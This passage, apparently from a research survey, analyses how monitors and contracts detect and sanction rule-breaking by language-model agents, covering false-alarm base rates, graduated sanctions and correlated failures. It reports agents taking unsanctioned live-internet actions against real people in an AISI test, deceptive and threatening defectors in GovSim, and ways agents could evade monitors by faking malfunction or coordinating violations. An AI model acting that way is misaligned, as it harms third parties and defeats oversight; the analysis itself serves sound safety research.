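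Until then, withholding payment for a failed batch and repeating the check is easier to justify than taking the host's deposit. The repeat should run on a machine with the same hardware and software as the host's. Otherwise, a mismatch between the two machines could cause both failures, and the second would add no evidence, as with the three-strikes rule for vehicles.

Some networks may not need a tolerance threshold. Karvonen and colleagues cite work showing that specially written programs can give identical results every time if the model, software and chip are all fixed. A verifier could then require an exact match, but only from hosts that use the prescribed setup.

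## Language-model agents under shared rules

Designers of language-model agents often write the rules in ordinary language, such as "keep customers' personal data private" or "stay within the scope of the task". A monitor then has to judge whether each act broke a rule before it can determine whether an agent breaks rules too often. By contrast, a validator's contradictory signatures prove an offence, and a verifier can compare an AI host's calculations with its own.

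### Deciding whether an act broke a rule

Suppose an agent gives a customer's address to a courier. One reader of the privacy rule may call this a violation, while another may consider it a normal part of delivery. Observing more deliveries won't settle which reading is right, because the two readers will disagree about each one.

These mistakes are classification errors, and they come before any statistical error. Suppose the judge, which may be a person or another model, wrongly flags 5% of permitted acts, but the monitor believes the figure is 3%. The likelihood-ratio test from the section on continuous monitoring, set to detect a rise from 3% to 5% with a false alarm limit of 5%, would then raise an alarm against an honest agent after 500 to 600 acts on average. The limit on false alarms holds only if the monitor doesn't underestimate the judge's error rate. To measure that rate, the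 monitor needs a sample of acts whose correct classification it already knows, and a new sample whenever the agents' tasks change.

Rules in ordinary language also seldom prescribe probabilities, so there is usually no figure like the shared channel's 0.2 to test against, and many different acts may comply with the same rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore defines a contract by a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining a task or referring it to someone else, and grades the agent's whole sequence of steps. For example, an agent handling a refund request could satisfy the contract by paying the refund, refusing it with a reason or passing the request to a person. This avoids the kind of false alarm that Clifton and Riché's agents raised over equally good routes to a coin.

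Software can check some rules exactly. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) examines each tool call, such as a request to make a payment, before the tool runs. If the call breaks a rule, the system blocks it, redirects it to a safe alternative or refers it to a person. Its reports also distinguish failures by the agent from failures of the conditions the contract assumed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) presents a theorem that, under stated assumptions, an agent's contract holds at every moment, and uses a computing budget as its example. Such a contract needs no tolerance margin or evidence threshold, but it covers only what software can measure, which includes a spending limit but not a rule like "treat customers fairly".

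### Contracts that allow for lapses

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposed a compromise for agents that behave unpredictably. The contract divides the rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. Three numbers define compliance. With a probability of at least p for each condition,

- the agent breaks no hard rule during the session, and
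- whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

Here δ is a tolerance margin and k is the number of turns allowed for recovery. With 20 soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, an agent may break two soft rules indefinitely. If it breaks a third, it has three turns to correct itself. An agent that knows the contract can exceed the margin in three of every four turns and still comply.

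A given p is harder to meet in longer sessions. An agent that keeps every hard rule in 99.9% of turns completes 95% of 50-turn sessions without a violation, but only 90% of 100-turn sessions. With p = 0.95, it satisfies the contract at 50 turns but not at 100.

Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. With contracts, the monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went undetected without them. Agents without contracts have no list of rules to check, so this comparison doesn't show how accurate the monitor is. Recovery succeeded every time for the most advanced models and as little as 17% of the time for others, so a recovery period that suits one model may be pointless for another.

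The framework also calculates a drift score, intended as an early warning. By default, the score gives 60% weight to broken rules and 40% to how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference session, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.5 raises the score by 0.2, as much as breaking a third of the rules if all rules have equal weight. An agent that finds a better way to do its job can therefore score as badly as one that breaks rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proved a quantitative theorem on how well such contracts hold up as conditions change.

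In these contracts, p is the reliability required of the agent. The monitor still has to establish that the agent achieves it, and none of these numbers sets the evidence threshold for doing so. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) compares Wald's sequential test with a standard fixed-sample test. If an agent complies in 95% of sessions, the sequential test needs about 58 sessions to show that its reliability exceeds 85%, while the fixed-sample test needs 184. For teams that check continuously, the paper uses a betting test in which the gambler wins when the agents succeed. Like the regret audit, this test puts the burden of proof on the agents. In the paper's tests, the average time to a certificate ranged from about 15 to about 404 missions depending on the size of the bet, but false certificates stayed within the 5% limit.

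Sometimes the monitor cannot reach a verdict, for example because the software that evaluates a rule has crashed. Bhardwaj and colleagues record such actions as unevaluated and leave them out of the compliance rate. If 80 of 100 actions comply, 5 break a rule and 15 have no verdict, the rate is 80/85, or 94%. Counting the missing verdicts as violations would lower it to 80%, and counting them as compliant would raise it to 95%. Leaving them out does not bias the rate if verdicts go missing at random, but it inflates the rate for an agent whose violations are harder to evaluate than its compliant actions.

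### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. One example of a violation rate comes from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security challenge. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safety filters for the test.

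Suppose a monitor detects 90% of runs with a violation and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table applies these error rates to 100,000 runs, first at AISI's rate and then at 1 in 1,000.

| | 10 in 122 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 8,197 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 7,377 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,590 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 62% | 1.8% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns. The number of compliant runs, which produce the false alarms, barely changes, while correct alarms become about 80 times rarer. For even half of the alarms to be correct at the lower deviation rate, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

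These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate how often deployed agents break rules. The rate from AISI's test also combines models that behaved very differently. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the seven models had the same number of runs, Mythos 5 would have broken the rules in about half of its runs. An alarm about Mythos 5 would then be correct about 95% of the time, but an alarm about any of the five models with no recorded violations would probably be false.

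The share of alarms that are correct affects which sanction is reasonable. When 62% are correct, restricting an agent after an alarm is worthwhile if stopping a real offender prevents at least 0.6 times as much harm as restricting an innocent agent causes. When 1.8% are correct, it has to prevent about 55 times as much. A designer who expects violations to be rare therefore needs a first response that does very little harm to an innocent agent, such as a second check. If the monitor acts only when two judges with independent errors both flag a run, the share of correct alarms rises from 1.8% to about 24%, while detection falls from 90% to 81%.

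### Graduated sanctions and quarantine

*Deliberative Curation* also starts with a mild response. Its agents propose entries for a shared knowledge base and vote on them. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning, then a limit on how often it can act, then a suspension of privileges, and finally a ban. Violations within a 50-round window count towards the next level, and serious ones, such as coordinated manipulation, count for more than poor content.

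Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may have no record of a sanction from the previous round. A sanction limits the damage such an agent can do but cannot deter it. The protocol therefore enforces its restrictions through access controls and notifies the agent's operator at higher sanction levels.

The quarantine for malfunctioning agents, described in the opening section, gives their votes less weight and moves their contributions to a low-priority queue. If nobody repairs an agent within a time limit, it faces the ordinary sanctions. The protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction, and errors that consistently favour bad entries or oppose good ones as a sign of malice. This test seems unreliable for language models. A model that misunderstands what counts as a good source makes the same mistake every time and so looks malicious, while an attacker can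 add random errors to pass as malfunctioning.

The paper claims that the protocol limits the probability that an honest or malfunctioning agent ever reaches the second level of sanctions, but it doesn't state the limit or how many violations trigger each level. One argument for the limit is that a 50-round window is wide enough to keep occasional errors from adding up. However, if the number of violations required is fixed, a wider window gives errors more time to accumulate.

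Suppose a monitor checks ten separate 50-round windows over 500 rounds, and three violations in any window trigger a sanction.

| Chance that an honest agent gets a violation in a round | Sanctioned in one window | Sanctioned at least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 5% | 46% | over 99% |

With 10-round windows, the first agent's risk over 500 rounds would fall from 13% to 0.6%. The second row could describe an agent that never breaks a rule but whose judge wrongly flags 5% of its actions.

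The paper tests the protocol on 100 simulated agents, which follow programmed rules and are not language models. There are seven types, including honest, malicious, malfunctioning and lazy agents. Each simulation runs for 500 rounds and is repeated 30 times at each of two levels of adversity. At the higher level, only 25% of agents are honest. Some of the paper's claims are much better supported than others.

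| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Every proposed entry eventually gets a decision | Proof sketch, from time limits and caps on disputes and resubmissions |
| Hiding votes until voting closes improves the share of accepted entries that are good | Simulated: 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points |
| Giving more weight to agents with good records improves that share | Simulated: 3.2 to 6.9 percentage points |
| Honest agents earn better reputations than malicious ones | Informal argument, which the paper concedes is circular |
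| Wrongful sanctions stay below a limit | Informal argument |
| Graduated sanctions protect the knowledge base | Not tested |

The last claim remains untested because no agent in the simulation committed enough violations to receive even a warning. Removing the sanctions changed nothing. Yet the paper reports that 3.3% of honest and malfunctioning agents were wrongly sanctioned at the second level or above in the milder setting, and 6.8% in the harder one. The percentages are the same with the sanctions removed, so they cannot be rates of actual sanctions. The simulation therefore provides no evidence of how often the protocol would punish agents wrongly.

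### One uncooperative agent in a group of four

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to measure how much damage a single agent can do. In the test environment, GovSim, four agents discuss and then decide how much to take from a shared resource, such as a stock of fish. The resource collapses if they take too much. A game lasts at most 12 rounds.

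The researchers made one agent uncooperative in one of six ways:

- Greedy exploitation takes more than a fair share.
- Strategic deception uses cooperative promises to hide a plan to defect.
- Threats pressure the others into giving up their share.
- Punishment harms agents that break the rules, even at a cost to the punisher.
- First-mover advantage takes a large amount early, so the others have to accept less.
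- Panic buying takes too much for fear that others will do so first.

Another model wrote several complete plans for the uncooperative agent, chose the most effective one and revised it after each round. The table shows average results. Overuse is the share of withdrawal decisions that exceeded the sustainable amount.

| Model | All cooperate: rounds survived | All cooperate: overuse | One uncooperative: rounds survived | One uncooperative: overuse |
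|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 0% | 6.0 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 0% | 5.2 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 8% | 3.5 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 34% | 2.0 | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 24% | 4.6 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 43% | 1.0 | 80% |

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's abstract omits this qualification. Groups of Mistral 7B agents destroyed the resource in the first round even when all four agents were supposed to cooperate. Overuse alone would therefore be poor evidence of bad intent. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, greedy and first-mover agents caused the fastest collapse. Groups with deceptive agents lasted longer, and groups with a punishing agent lasted longest because that agent cooperated until another took too much.

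In one plan, a punishing agent takes 6 to 8 units per round and warns the others that if anyone takes more than 8, it will take 40 in every remaining round. In the example, another agent takes 15, and the punishment begins in round 7. This rule is a grim trigger, meaning that a single excess brings permanent punishment, without the forgiveness that helps a group survive mistakes.

The limit of 8 is stricter than necessary to sustain the resource. In the cooperative games with GPT models, each agent collected 120 units over 12 rounds, or 10 per round, without any overuse. An agent with this plan would have punished that group almost at once unless its warnings had persuaded the others to take less. The punishment of 40 units per round equals the four cooperative agents' combined catch per round. It harms everyone who depends on the resource, as a price war harms every member of the Green–Porter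 cartel, but it may also destroy the resource itself.

Three people checked whether the agents behaved as intended and recognised the assigned behaviour in 29 of 30 conversations. This suggests people can identify fairly open misconduct, but all 30 conversations were supposed to contain it, so the check cannot measure the false alarm rate. Kulshreshtha and colleagues also did not test countermeasures. They treat punishment as a kind of uncooperative behaviour, so their results cannot show whether a well-designed sanction would have saved the resource.

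### Whether language models respond to sanctions

Economists usually use a public goods game to study this question in people. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens. In some versions, players see what others contributed and can then pay to punish them.

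*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in such a game. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, whereas the language-model agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The agents don't appear to have retaliated, since the amount of punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the amount it dealt out in the next round (correlations between −0.13 and +0.12).

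If these results apply more widely, the trigger condition from the opening section is a poor guide for language-model agents, which may ignore later sanctions. Access restrictions can still limit the harm, and the agents' operators may respond to fines.

Another obstacle is that punishing uses up the punisher's own resources, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studies this problem by letting agents choose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Agents spend one token for each unit of reward or punishment they assign. According to the paper's title, reasoning models become free-riders. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and a setting for how visible punishments are. An automatic monitor with its own budget, like the software that penalizes validators, does not depend on agents'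 willingness to spend their own resources.

### Agents that fail together

Language-model agents that work in a group are often copies of one model with different instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how often such copies fail together. In each mission, one agent completed a task and handed over to a second, and fixed code checked whether each agent had followed its hard rules. The main experiment had 18,000 missions, and a third of them used the same model in both roles.

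When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. A difficult mission or a poor handover can also cause both to fail. But using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures, so sharing a model accounts for part of it. Using a model from another company made no significant further difference.

If two agents each fail in 39% of missions, close to the rate in this experiment, and their failures are independent, both fail in 15% of missions. With 90% overlap, both fail in about 37%, so using the second agent as a safety check adds almost no protection. Similarly, if the second judge's false alarms in the base-rate example overlap with the first judge's to the same extent, the share of correct alarms at the lower rate stays below 2% instead of rising to 24%.

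When every agent in a chain has to succeed, however, shared failures make the chain succeed more often than independence would predict, because the failures fall on the same missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid assuming either pattern by measuring how often combinations of agents succeed together and calculating the worst case consistent with those measurements. In a test with four agents and 717 missions, data on single agents and pairs guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 25%, at the chosen level of confidence. Adding data on groups of three raised this guarantee to 41%.

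Dependence between results can also make a continuously running test unreliable. In an example from the same paper, a single hidden coin toss determines whether all missions succeed or all fail. Each mission has a 50% chance of success, but a betting test meant to issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time certifies the system half the time. After eight successes, the gambler's wealth has passed 20, although all eight results came from one toss. The same error occurs when a monitor pools reports from many copies of a model and counts each report as separate evidence.

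Monitoring each agent separately can completely miss a collective deviation. For example, ten agents might each break a rule in 1% of rounds. If they do so independently, three or more will break it in the same round about once in 9,000 rounds. If they break it together because of a shared fault or an agreement between them, all ten will do so about once in 100 rounds. Each agent's violation rate is 1% in both cases, so all ten would comply with a contract that tolerates 1%.

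*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues more generally that contracts for individual agents become insufficient once a group passes a certain threshold. In the example, a monitor could detect the difference by also counting how many agents break the rules in the same round. The count would not show whether they had coordinated or shared a fault, so it would justify pausing the whole group for investigation before it justified punishing any member.
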